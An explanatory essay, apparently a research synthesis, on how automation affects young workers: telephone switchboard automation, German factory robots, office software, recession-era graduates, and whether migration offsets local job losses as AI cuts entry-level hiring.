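Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The telephone company AT&T hired mainly young white women with a high-school education for this work, and in the 1910s it employed more women than any other American firm. Up to 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators had to hire about 400 in a decade, so far more women passed through the job than held it at any one time.

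Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies converted more than half of the network to dial phones, which let callers connect their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024, *Answering the Call of Automation*) used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. Using the censuses of 1910 to 1940, they compared changes in young women's work in the cities that had switched with changes in cities that still had manual exchanges.

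The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where jobs were already plentiful. City size was by far the best predictor of a switch, because large networks needed many operators. The researchers adjusted for it. Otherwise the timing was often arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Before the switches, young women's employment had followed similar paths in both groups of cities.

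After a city switched to dial telephone service, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, and nearly 2% of all young women's jobs in the city disappeared permanently. The companies gave the remaining work, long-distance and emergency calls, to older, more experienced operators. Young white American-born women made up 69% of telephone-company operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940. The payroll records show a similar pattern in AI-exposed jobs today, with employment falling among beginners while experienced staff stay.

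Women already working as operators were harmed, however. Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 of them from one census to the next and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. They used family trees that genealogists had posted online to trace women who had changed their names on marriage. Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators at the next census, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than their jobs would otherwise have paid, and some had moved to another city.

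Women who reached working age after the switch did better. Their employment rate did not change, because they found other jobs. The table shows how a switch changed the mix of jobs among working women, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.49 (not significant) | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
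| Beauty parlor worker | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Sales clerk | +0.18 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Other office clerk | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.31 (not significant) |
| Typical pay of occupations held | −1.9% | −0.2% (not significant) |

Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. Across both age groups, the growth in restaurant work equaled more than half of the lost operator jobs, so newcomers could be worse off even though the employment rate held steady.

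The employment estimate is also imprecise. The lost operator jobs were equal to 0.66% of all young women in a city, including those who did not work. The estimated change in young women's employment rate was +0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. An estimate with that much error could easily have missed a fall of less than 1.2 points, and so could have missed the effect even if every lost job had left a woman out of work. The growth in secretarial and restaurant jobs is therefore better evidence that newcomers found other work.

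The estimate also averages over cities that had switched anywhere from a few months to two decades before a census. Women who left school just as the exchange closed could have had a bad year or two that the average does not show.

### Robots in German factories, 1994 to 2014

German factories installed many robots without laying off many workers. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studies 402 local labor markets using social security records that follow each worker between employers. It predicts each area's robot use with the same shift-share and instrument method as the studies of Chinese imports. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs, but growth in services offset this loss.

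The records identify individual workers, so the researchers could break down each change in employment by what the people involved were doing in 1994. The table shows the percentage change in local employment for each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers.

| Situation in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| In the sector, and at the same plant in 2014 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| In the sector, but at a different plant in 2014 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
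| Not yet in the labor market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| Working in a different sector locally | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Working in another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Not employed | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

People who had not yet started work in 1994 account for just over half of the lost manufacturing jobs. The later figures don't support the stronger claim in *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier version of the research, that the loss came solely from fewer new jobs for young entrants. Existing workers became more likely to stay at their plant and less likely to move to another factory, and on balance their numbers fell slightly. Those who had to leave their plant or the industry lost earnings.

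Young people also accounted for most of the growth outside manufacturing. Much of it was in business services such as IT, cleaning and security, which vary widely in pay and skill. The estimates for young entrants are fairly imprecise. Under the stricter of the two methods used for calculating margins of error, neither the loss in factories nor the gain elsewhere is significant at the usual 5% level.

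Factories kept their staff mainly by giving them different work. About three-quarters of the increase in people staying at their plant came from workers who changed occupation there, usually to jobs with fewer routine tasks and higher typical pay. American employers may be doing something similar with AI, since employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs has held up, but the payroll studies do not show whether those workers' tasks have changed.

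In the half of German areas with stronger unions, robots were associated with a smaller loss of factory jobs for young entrants (0.13%, against 0.42% in the other half) and with more existing workers keeping their jobs. The differences are imprecise and the areas may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that unions help beginners. It does count against the idea that firms could protect existing staff only at newcomers' expense.

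Young Germans also changed their education. For each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. The average area gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, which would imply that the degree share rose by half a point and the apprenticeship share fell by 0.4 points. Dauth and colleagues think the overall effect on young people may even have been positive in the long run. That depends on how much the degrees raised their pay and what the extra years of study cost them, neither of which the comparison of areas measures.

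### Office software and higher entry requirements

When computers spread through American offices, many jobs remained but became harder to get. Office and administrative support jobs, such as secretary and billing clerk, peaked at nearly 17% of US employment in 1980 and fell below 13% over the following decades. The share of workers in these jobs with a college degree rose from less than 1% in 1950 to 21% in 2015. Education levels rose in other occupations too, so this trend alone does not show that software caused the increase.

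In *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (2022), Dillender and Forsythe looked for more direct evidence in over 8 million ads for this kind of work, from 2007 and 2010–16. When a firm began to ask for new software skills in a job, it also asked for more education and added tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. For example, a secretary who no longer had to type every letter could prepare the accounts. NBER's summary of the study, *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), notes that firms were already asking for more education in the years before they adopted the software. Some of the increase may therefore have had other causes, such as employers becoming choosier after the 2008–09 recession, when many people were looking for work.

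The researchers also compared commuting zones, using another shift-share measure to predict software use. Where use was one standard deviation higher, office support employment was about 1 percentage point lower, but the overall employment rate was 1 point higher. College-educated women gained all the extra jobs. College graduates in office support earned about 3% more, while workers without degrees outside office support earned about 4% less. The researchers got similar results when they left out the largest commuting zones, where office-heavy industries cluster.

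These figures cover all ages, so they do not show how beginners fared. But higher requirements matter most to people with little to put on an application. A school-leaver who could once have started as a typist had to compete with graduates for the same post. AI could raise requirements again, this time for graduates. If AI drafts the reports a junior analyst used to write, a firm may still employ analysts but expect them to supervise the drafting from their first day.

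### The cost of starting work in a bad year

Even young people who find other work can earn less for years. The evidence comes mostly from recessions, which leave some graduating classes with far fewer openings than others. In *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (2010), Lisa Kahn studied white men who graduated from American colleges between 1979 and 1989. Those who graduated when unemployment was high earned less throughout the nearly two decades she followed them, and they worked in lower-level occupations.

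In Canada, the earnings losses from graduating in a recession faded sooner, after about ten years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found this in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* by linking university records to data on earnings and employers. Recession graduates started at lower-paying firms and caught up by moving to better ones. The more advantaged moved quickly, while some of the others never fully recovered. In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter (2019) studied Americans of all education levels who entered the labor market between 1976 and 2015, and found lasting losses for those who started in recessions, especially the less advantaged.

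A temporary pay gap can still add up to a large loss. If a graduate starts on 10% less than earlier graduates did and the gap closes evenly over ten years, the total loss is about half a year's pay.

This research on recessions is an imperfect guide to AI, because a recession hits most employers and then ends. Graduates who miss out on jobs exposed to AI today can apply to employers that are still hiring, so their first job may be better than it would be in a recession. But catching up may be harder, because Canadian graduates recovered by changing firms, and both hiring and departures have slowed in the United States since 2022. If AI has permanently cut junior analyst jobs, graduates who take shop work can't count on those jobs coming back.

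### Why newcomers found other work

Telephone operators lost their jobs suddenly and in large numbers, and Feigenbaum and Gross examined why the young women who came after them could still find work. They found no sign that employers paid these women less, although the wage data are too limited to rule out a 10% fall. The women did not push other groups out of secretarial or restaurant jobs. Automation did not create a local boom through cheaper phone calls either, because telephone companies usually raised their prices when they automated.

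The best-fitting explanation is that employers found new uses for these workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. The researchers suggest that some employers had already wanted such staff but could not compete with the telephone company for them.

This adjustment took place while office work was expanding nationally. The share of working women outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% by 1950. But young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Newcomers also seem to have fared worse in manufacturing cities, where most of the other jobs went to men. Newcomers needed other employers that were growing and willing to hire them.

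Both conditions are harder for graduates to meet now. Dial telephones replaced operators but could not do secretarial work, whereas generative AI can do parts of many of the jobs a graduate might try next. A young person who can't find work as a programmer may apply for jobs in marketing, accounting or customer service, which also score high on measures of exposure to AI.

The fall in exposed jobs since November 2022 is also larger, at about 6% of employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample, compared with the nearly 2% of young women's jobs lost when telephone switchboards were automated. AI probably did not cause all of the recent fall, but the young people affected need other work whatever the cause.

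Feigenbaum and Gross expect most automation today to be more gradual than the switch to dial phones, which should give people more time to prepare. A girl who was twelve when her city switched could plan for another job, but a 22-year-old accounting graduate has already spent four years preparing for one that may be scarce. In that respect, the graduate is more like the operators who lost their jobs than the women who came after them.

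There are some signs that demand is moving to new employers, as it did for secretaries. In education, health care and public administration, the American Community Survey shows young people's employment growing faster in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, although the payroll data show a different pattern. A hospital that hires a young data analyst may be the modern counterpart of the doctor who hired a stenographer. Cuts to federal spending could reduce this demand.

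### Where young people are going now

No published study has followed young people who were turned down for exposed jobs to see what they did next. In the payroll records, growth in less exposed jobs offset about two-thirds of the fall in exposed employment for 22-to-25-year-olds, which suggests that many found other work. But the records show only totals for each group of jobs, so the people hired into less exposed jobs may not be the ones who were turned down for exposed jobs. Some may be warehouse workers who never went to college, for example.

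The alternatives are also often a step down for graduates, because workers in the occupations least exposed to AI usually do not have a degree. The teenagers who went into restaurants instead of telephone exchanges took a similar step down. Occupations in the middle of the exposure range may offer better options, but the payroll totals do not show how many graduates have taken them.

The St. Louis Fed's employment rate for 18-to-24-year-olds has fallen, which suggests that some young people have not found work at all. The rate covers students and people who never sought a job exposed to AI, so the fall does not measure how many people could not find work because of AI. But it does suggest that other employers have not absorbed young people as fully as they seem to have done after the switch to dial phones.

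Dodini and Smith report that students in Texas may already be responding, but they do not say how many have changed course or which subjects have gained students. Young Germans responded to factory robots by going to university, which took them away from the work the robots were doing. Many American degrees now lead toward work exposed to AI, so switching subjects or choosing vocational training could make more sense for students than studying for longer.

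Changes in what students choose to study will take time to affect the job market. The first students to start a four-year degree after ChatGPT's release are due to graduate in 2027, so most of the young graduates in the data so far enrolled before it. If many students leave computer science because of a hiring slump that ends before they graduate, employers could face a shortage of programmers.

The study of college majors by Orr and colleagues could show how well graduates do when they are redirected into other work. It separates majors that lead to jobs where AI mostly assists people from those that lead to jobs where it mostly automates the work. If graduates in the second group of majors find jobs as quickly as earlier classes but earn less for years, that would suggest redirection kept them employed at the expense of their pay.

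## Whether migration absorbs local job losses

Most of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators found other work nearby. Graduates who can't find a first job in San Jose can also look in other cities, and Abrahams and Levy expect many to do so. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about how many people move when local jobs disappear and how much moving helps them.

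### How much people move after a local slump

Unemployment in Massachusetts rose from an average of 3.2% in 1987, three points below the national rate, to 9.0% in 1991, more than two points above it. *Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) used 40 years of data on American states to measure how long such slumps last. After a typical fall in employment, a state's unemployment rate rose, then returned to normal within about five to seven years because workers left. Employment stayed lower. An initial 1% fall grew to about 1.7% after four years and settled at about 1.5%.

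Wages also fell and took about ten years to recover. But house prices fell with them, so pay changed little relative to living costs. Blanchard and Katz concluded that people moved mainly because they couldn't find work, not because pay had dropped. The same motive would apply to young people today, since employers have cut hiring in jobs exposed to AI but not starting pay.

Blanchard and Katz estimated migration indirectly, as the part of a change in employment that changes in unemployment and workforce participation did not account for. For example, if employment falls by 1%, and higher unemployment and lower participation each account for 0.2 points, the method attributes the other 0.6 points to people leaving. That is correct only if employers caused the fall. If a thousand workers move to Florida for the weather, employment in their home state also falls, and the method would count this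 as a slump that migration immediately offset.

*Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States* (Dao, Furceri and Loungani, 2017) compared this method with direct records of moves between states, which begin in 1990. The older method implied that of every ten workers who lose employment in a state, six leave within a year, two become unemployed and two stop looking for work. The direct records, together with a shift-share measure that isolates changes in employers' demand, showed no statistically significant net departure in the first year. Almost all of the initial loss was unemployment. People moved over longer periods, so Dao and colleagues still accept the core of the 1992 result. But they found that the migration response within five years had weakened since the early 1990s, because fewer people were leaving struggling states.

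Foschi, House and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that migration still matters. They predicted changes in local employment between 1976 and 2021 from each area's industry mix and the national growth of about 1,000 industries. The table shows how much of each change in employment came from each of three possible sources.

| Source of the change in employment | States, first year | States, after five years | Commuting zones, first year | Commuting zones, after five years |
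|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 82% | 24% | 56% | 9% |
| Participation in the workforce | 4% | 15% | 33% | 34% |
| Population (mostly migration) | 14% | 61% | 11% | 57% |

Migration starts slowly but accounts for most of the change after five years. In commuting zones, unemployment accounts for only 9% of the change after five years, while labor force participation accounts for a third. A place could therefore look as if it had recovered from a slump, with unemployment nearly back to normal, even though many residents had given up looking for work.

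The 60% figure does not hold for every kind of shock. Foschi and colleagues found that population hardly responded to changes in defense spending across metropolitan areas from 2001 to 2016.

Foschi and colleagues also dispute that people have become less responsive to local job gains and losses. The share of people moving between states each year fell from the 1970s to the early 2000s and has since leveled off at roughly 3%. But the share of job gains and losses that population changes absorb has stayed roughly constant since the 1950s. They think Dao and colleagues found a weaker response mostly because the job losses faded sooner.

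Kovak (2025), an economist who discussed the study, pointed out that mobility can fall even when migration's share of the adjustment stays the same. Suppose a slump once cut a city's population by 1.2% and its employment rate by 0.8%, so migration accounted for 60% of the two combined. If a similar slump now cuts them by 0.6% and 0.4%, the share is still 60%, but only half as many people have moved. An ageing population, for example, could reduce both responses. A constant 60% therefore doesn't mean that many graduates would leave a struggling city today.

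Studies of past recessions suggest that much of the damage from local job losses remained despite migration. In *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions*, Hershbein and Stuart (2024) found that areas that lost more jobs in the recessions from 1973 through 2009 had lasting declines in employment and population relative to other areas. Their employment rates and earnings per person also stayed lower, because population did not fall enough to match the lost jobs. In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, Yagan (2019) found that each extra percentage point of local unemployment in 2007–09 lowered the employment rate of working-age people in 2015 by more than 0.3 percentage points.

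### Why people stayed in some factory towns

The China shock is the best-known case in which few people moved. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that population fell only among immigrants and among American-born people aged 25 to 39.

*Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, by Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, compares the effects of industrial robots and import competition across American local labor markets. Both greatly reduced factory employment, but only robots led to a sizable fall in population. The researchers attribute the difference to jobs outside manufacturing, which robots reduced and imports did not. A laid-off machinist can stay and switch jobs if local warehouses and construction firms are still hiring. If those employers are cutting back as well, the machinist has more reason to leave, and outsiders have less reason to come.

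The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the China shock did cost people without any college education jobs outside manufacturing.

*A Shock by Any Other Name?* (Bassler, Rinz and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: people may not have moved after import shocks because the shocks eliminated few jobs in any one year. The paper recalculates several measures of local shocks for the same commuting zones from 1994 to 2016 and expresses each in terms of its effect on local jobs. A one-standard-deviation improvement in a place's mix of growing industries raised employment growth by 2.7 percentage points that year, while an equivalent reduction in Chinese competition raised it by about 0.06 points. But annual comparisons can miss losses that build up slowly. The estimated harm from imports grew between seven and ten years after a shock, although it was statistically significant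 only in the tenth year.

Bassler and colleagues conclude that policymakers should look for past shocks that closely resemble their own. They consider the evidence on general employment shocks a better guide than the evidence on trade when a locally important industry is shrinking nationwide. The software slump in San Francisco fits that description, so migration might respond more strongly there than it did in Hickory. The response would be stronger still if the losses spread to restaurants and shops, as Chakravorti expects, because displaced workers would then have fewer local alternatives.

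### Most of the adjustment is people who never arrive

Bassler and colleagues used tax returns to follow moves between commuting zones from 1989 to 2018. When a place's job growth worsened by one standard deviation, arrivals fell by about 5% that year and departures rose by about 3%. Over five years, arrivals were still down by about 3%, but the rise in departures was no longer detectable.

In a hypothetical city of a million residents, 38,000 people arrive and 38,000 leave in a normal year. A shock that left employment 2.7% smaller would reduce arrivals by about 1,900 and add about 1,100 departures, leaving the population 3,000, or 0.3%, smaller than otherwise. Migration would have absorbed about a ninth of the loss in the first year, which matches the 11% that Foschi and colleagues found for commuting zones using a different method.

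Other researchers also find that arrivals matter more than departures. Foschi and colleagues found this in both booms and slumps. In *Recessions and Local Labor Market Hysteresis* (2020), an earlier version of their recession study, Hershbein and Stuart attribute the fall in population mainly to fewer people moving in. Dao and colleagues found that migration picks up during recessions mostly because more people move to states that are doing relatively well. Departures from the weaker states rise by less, and later.

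Foschi and colleagues cite a possible reason from the economist Joan Monras. People may first decide whether to move, for reasons such as finishing college or wanting to live with a partner, and only then compare destinations. Conditions at home would then have little effect on who leaves, while conditions elsewhere would strongly affect where they go. New graduates fit this description well because many expect to move for a first job anyway.

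A cut in entry-level hiring would therefore reduce a city's population mostly because young people would settle elsewhere, which is easy to miss. Bassler and colleagues' records may understate how strongly new graduates respond, because they cover only regular tax filers and so probably leave out many people who have just started work.

### Do graduates move more readily?

Software developers and analysts may respond to local job losses differently from factory workers. John Bound and Harry Holzer (2000) found that in the 1980s, population responded little to local demand for workers among people with no more than a high-school education. Abigail Wozniak (2010) found that college graduates' choices of where to live respond strongly to local demand. Foschi and colleagues found a similar difference between counties. After five years, population changes accounted for 62% of the employment response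 in the best-educated fifth of counties and 49% in the rest. They observed the age but not the education of people who moved, and people aged 25 to 39 responded most.

Matthew Notowidigdo argues in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (2020) that falling rents and government payments make up for more of less-educated people's losses. This, rather than difficulty moving, may be why they stay put. If so, graduates leave partly because less of their loss is offset when they stay. Either way, knowledge-heavy cities should adjust through migration faster than factory towns did.

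The closest precedent is the dot-com collapse, which hit graduates unusually hard. Jin (2026), in *Essays on Local Labor Markets*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, used online career profiles to follow college-educated workers through the 2001 recession and for 15 years afterward. Jin measured each commuting zone's shock by the rise in unemployment between the last quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001, which was more than two percentage points in San Jose and half a point in nearby Sacramento. The study compared graduates of the same sex, degree level and graduation year who had worked in the same industry and state before the recession.

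For each extra point of local unemployment, graduates were almost 0.3 percentage points less likely to be employed in 2003 and 2004, though their employment later recovered. By the middle of the decade, they were also about one percentage point more likely to be working in a different commuting zone. Even so, only about 14% of those still in work had moved by 2006.

The graduates from hard-hit places ended up where both pay and rents were lower. For each extra point of unemployment, they were in places in 2006 where employers paid about 1.1% less for comparable workers and the typical rent was 3% lower. By 2016 the pay gap had doubled and the rent gap had grown to 5%. For a worker earning $80,000 and paying $24,000 in rent, the 2006 figures mean losing about $880 in pay and saving about $720 in rent. The 2016 figures mean losing about $1,760 and saving $1,200. Lower rents thus made up for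 most of the lost pay, much as Blanchard and Katz found for whole states.

Some of this drop might have happened without a recession. San Jose already had very high pay and rents in 2000, so almost anyone who left would have moved somewhere cheaper. Comparing it with Sacramento does not solve this problem, because Sacramento was cheaper to begin with.

Employment losses were more than four times as large for technology workers as for others. Technology workers also ended up in lower-paying places, with a pay gap of 1.4% in 2006, compared with 1.0% for workers in other industries. It is not clear that they left more often, because the estimated increase in their moves was too small to be statistically significant.

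The workers in Jin's study already had jobs when the bust came, and they averaged more than ten years' experience. New graduates have fewer ties, so they may move more easily, but they have no work record to show an employer in another city. The data also exclude people who never put their careers online. If people who left professional work were less likely to keep an online profile, the study understates the harm.

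### When other cities have the same problem

A programmer who left San Jose in 2002 could go to a city where the technology slump had been milder. Moving would help much less if every city had cut programmer hiring.

This possibility also affects how economists should read the evidence on migration. The usual method compares the change in a place's population with the shock to that place. Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, show that this leaves out half of the decision, because people also consider conditions in the places they might go. In their model, the change in a place's population is approximately

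(2θ / σ) × (M / L) × (local shock − average shock in the places linked to it by migration)

Here θ is how strongly workers respond to differences in pay between places, and σ is how strongly demand for a place's labor responds to its wages. M / L is the share of residents who normally migrate.

Suppose the first two terms multiply to 0.5. If demand for labor falls 5% in Northport and stays the same elsewhere, Northport's population falls 2.5%. If demand also falls 4% in the cities that exchange people with Northport, the difference is only one point and the population falls 0.5%. People are equally willing to move in both cases, but a researcher who looked only at Northport in the second case might conclude that people there refuse to move.

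In general, this problem multiplies the usual estimate by (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ̃), where ρ is the correlation between shocks in places that exchange many migrants, and ρ̃ is what that correlation would be if moving were costless and people spread out according to the size of each place. If ρ is 0.8 and ρ̃ is 0.2, the estimate falls to a quarter (0.2 / 0.8) of the size it would otherwise have.

The problem is worse when people find it hard to change industry. A worker who can only make furniture faces the same Chinese competition in every furniture town. Borusyak and colleagues simulated such shocks using records of Brazilian workers and found that the usual method missed about half of the resulting migration.

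American evidence suggests that accounting for conditions in other states made only a modest difference for past shocks. When Foschi and colleagues added conditions in the states that people usually move to or from, the share of the employment change that migration absorbs rose from 61% to 67%. A state's own shocks had varied about six times as much as those in the other states, so people in a struggling state could usually find one that was doing better.

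AI could leave people with fewer places to move to for better prospects, because a programmer who moves from Northport to Millbrook, the invented factory and warehouse town, is just as exposed to AI there. If AI cuts openings for programmers by the same percentage everywhere, the city that had the best prospects will still have them. Changing occupation would then help more than changing city, and a programmer could do that in Northport, which also has hospitals and schools.

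How much migration can help depends on what caused the slump. If San Francisco's technology firms are cutting back because they hired too many people during the pandemic, a programmer can look for work at a bank in Charlotte or a hospital in Houston. If AI also reduces the number of programmers that banks and hospitals need, most of the benefit of moving disappears. Firms in some cities may adopt AI more slowly, which would give people a reason to move there, but perhaps only for a few years.

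### Why graduates may keep coming to a city that is getting worse

Graduates choosing a city compare their chances of finding work in each one, rather than how much those chances have fallen, so a city exposed to generative AI can lose more openings than others and still be the best place to look.

Suppose 1,000 graduates a year look for office jobs in each of two cities, Northport and Millbrook. Northport has 600 openings for them and Millbrook has 300. Employers then cut hiring by 25% in Northport, to 450, and by 20% in Millbrook, to 240. Graduates who do not get an office job earn $30,000 in other work in either city.

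| | Northport before | Northport after | Millbrook before | Millbrook after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an office job | 60% | 45% | 30% | 24% |
| Pay in an office job | $80,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Average pay, counting both outcomes | $60,000 | $52,500 | $39,000 | $37,200 |
| Rent for a year | $24,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Left after rent | $36,000 | $28,500 | $27,000 | $25,200 |

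Northport has had the larger fall on every measure, but graduates still do better there on average, though their advantage has shrunk from $9,000 to $3,300. Those who would have moved for $9,000 but not for $3,300 now stay away, so fewer graduates move there, though some still do. Northport would become the worse choice only if the chance of getting an office job there dropped below about 38%.

Arrivals would have to fall by a quarter, to 750, to bring the chance of a job in Northport back to 60%. But each graduate who stays away improves the chances of the rest, which makes the city more attractive again, so arrivals would probably stop falling before the chance of a job had fully recovered.

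If it did not, and the other 250 went to Millbrook, 1,250 graduates would compete there for 240 openings, and their chance of a job would fall from 24% to about 19%. The two cities together have 690 openings for 2,000 graduates, down from 900 openings before. Moving changes who gets those jobs and where the graduates without jobs live, but it does not create more jobs.

The example leaves out two ways moving could raise the total. Millbrook might have jobs that would stay vacant without new arrivals, or a growing supply of graduates might persuade firms to expand there, as Abrahams and Levy hope. Vacancies matter less in a national slowdown, when most cities have fewer openings than before, than when hiring is slow in only some places.

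Graduates may also follow people they know, which would make arrivals in established hubs slower to change. In another chapter of the dissertation, Jin and Heidi Artigue studied nearly 20,000 graduates who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or closures. Among those who moved, the odds of choosing a city were 0.9% higher if it had 1% more alumni of their college. By that estimate, a city with twice as many alumni would have almost twice the odds, other things being equal. Graduates of colleges with many alumni in San Francisco may therefore keep moving there after the job market weakens. Moving near alumni is a reasonable choice because they help people find work.

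### Rents and remote work

Rents can slow migration in both directions. When fewer people come to a city, rents should fall, which makes it easier to stay or move there. If a year's rent in Northport dropped by $3,000, its advantage over Millbrook would rise from $3,300 to $6,300, and some of the graduates it had lost would return. Lower rents would help renters there but also keep more job seekers in a city with fewer openings.

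High rents keep people out of cities where jobs are plentiful, and they have been driving graduates away from the most expensive cities since well before ChatGPT. *‘Superstar’ cities thrived on college graduates. Now they’re leaving*, a New York Times analysis reprinted in the Press Democrat, tracked moves by working-age people between metropolitan areas using a sample of millions of census records. For most of this century, the dozen metros with the highest living costs gained graduates from the rest of the country while losing workers without degrees. Departures of graduates from the San Francisco area had been growing for about a decade. During the pandemic, more graduates left San Francisco, San Jose, Los Angeles and Washington than moved in.

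Many went to cheaper large metros such as Phoenix, Atlanta, Houston and Tampa. Abrahams and Levy list Houston as a likely destination for graduates displaced by AI. If Houston gains graduates in the next few years, the cause could be AI displacement, as they forecast, or the continuing search for cheaper housing.

The same pre-trend would distort a study of San Francisco. If a city was already losing more graduates each year, a further loss after 2022 could easily look like an effect of AI. Kovak warns that migration studies often have this problem, even when other economic measures show no earlier trend. Places that were gaining people quickly before a shock may also keep growing afterward, which makes it look as if nobody moved in response.

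The newspaper's figures stop in the pandemic years and cover graduates of all working ages, so they can't show whether the classes of 2023 to 2026 have chosen different cities. The Census Bureau doesn't publish counts of moves between metros by age and education, so the reporters had to calculate them from individual records. Repeating that analysis with newer records for only people in their early twenties would be one of the most direct tests of whether graduates are moving in response to local job losses.

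Remote work makes the existing data harder to interpret. Someone can leave San Francisco for Phoenix and keep the same job, so a city can lose residents without losing any openings. The employee's spending moves too, which hurts cafés in San Francisco just as a layoff would. Remote work can also connect people in weak local job markets to employers elsewhere, much as commuting does. Foschi and colleagues found that when jobs in a state increased, people commuting from other states or taking second jobs accounted for almost a third of the increase in the first year.

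Beginners are the least likely to benefit from remote work. At the company that Emanuel and her co-authors studied, teams spread across several locations hired fewer inexperienced people. If other employers do the same, remote work gives experienced programmers more choice about where to live, while new graduates still depend on offices. Many of those offices are in the expensive cities that experienced workers are leaving.

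### Relief for the city and for the worker

If fewer newcomers arrive in San Jose, the remaining job seekers face less competition, but local businesses miss out on customers. If housing prices fall as a result, landlords and homeowners lose and renters gain. Blanchard and Katz found that pay after living costs changed little in struggling states, but that average combines a loss for homeowners with a gain for renters.

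Local recovery also does not mean that the people who lost work have recovered. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes an early version of Yagan's research, which followed two million workers and compared people employed by the same firms in different places. In 2014, workers who had been living in harder-hit areas when the Great Recession began were one percentage point less likely to have a job, even after allowing for local unemployment at the time, which had evened out across the country.

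Equitable Growth's *Why some parts of the United States will feel the effects of the Great Recession until 2021* reports that people who left hard-hit areas also became less likely to have a job, though less so than those who stayed. This gap may overstate the benefit of moving, since people with good prospects elsewhere are more likely to leave. In another version of the research, Yagan found that lost skills and lasting weak demand explained the damage better than a decline in migration did. If that is right, much of the harm would have remained even if moving had been easier.

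Graduates who avoid a weak city when they start their careers should fare better than people who lose a job there, because they have not spent years out of work. Their losses are harder to measure. A graduate who takes an office job in Chattanooga instead of San Jose may be just as well off after rent. One who takes a warehouse job in Chattanooga would not count as unemployed in either city, but would still miss the first few years of a career. Data on where young people live would not distinguish these two graduates unless it also included their occupations.
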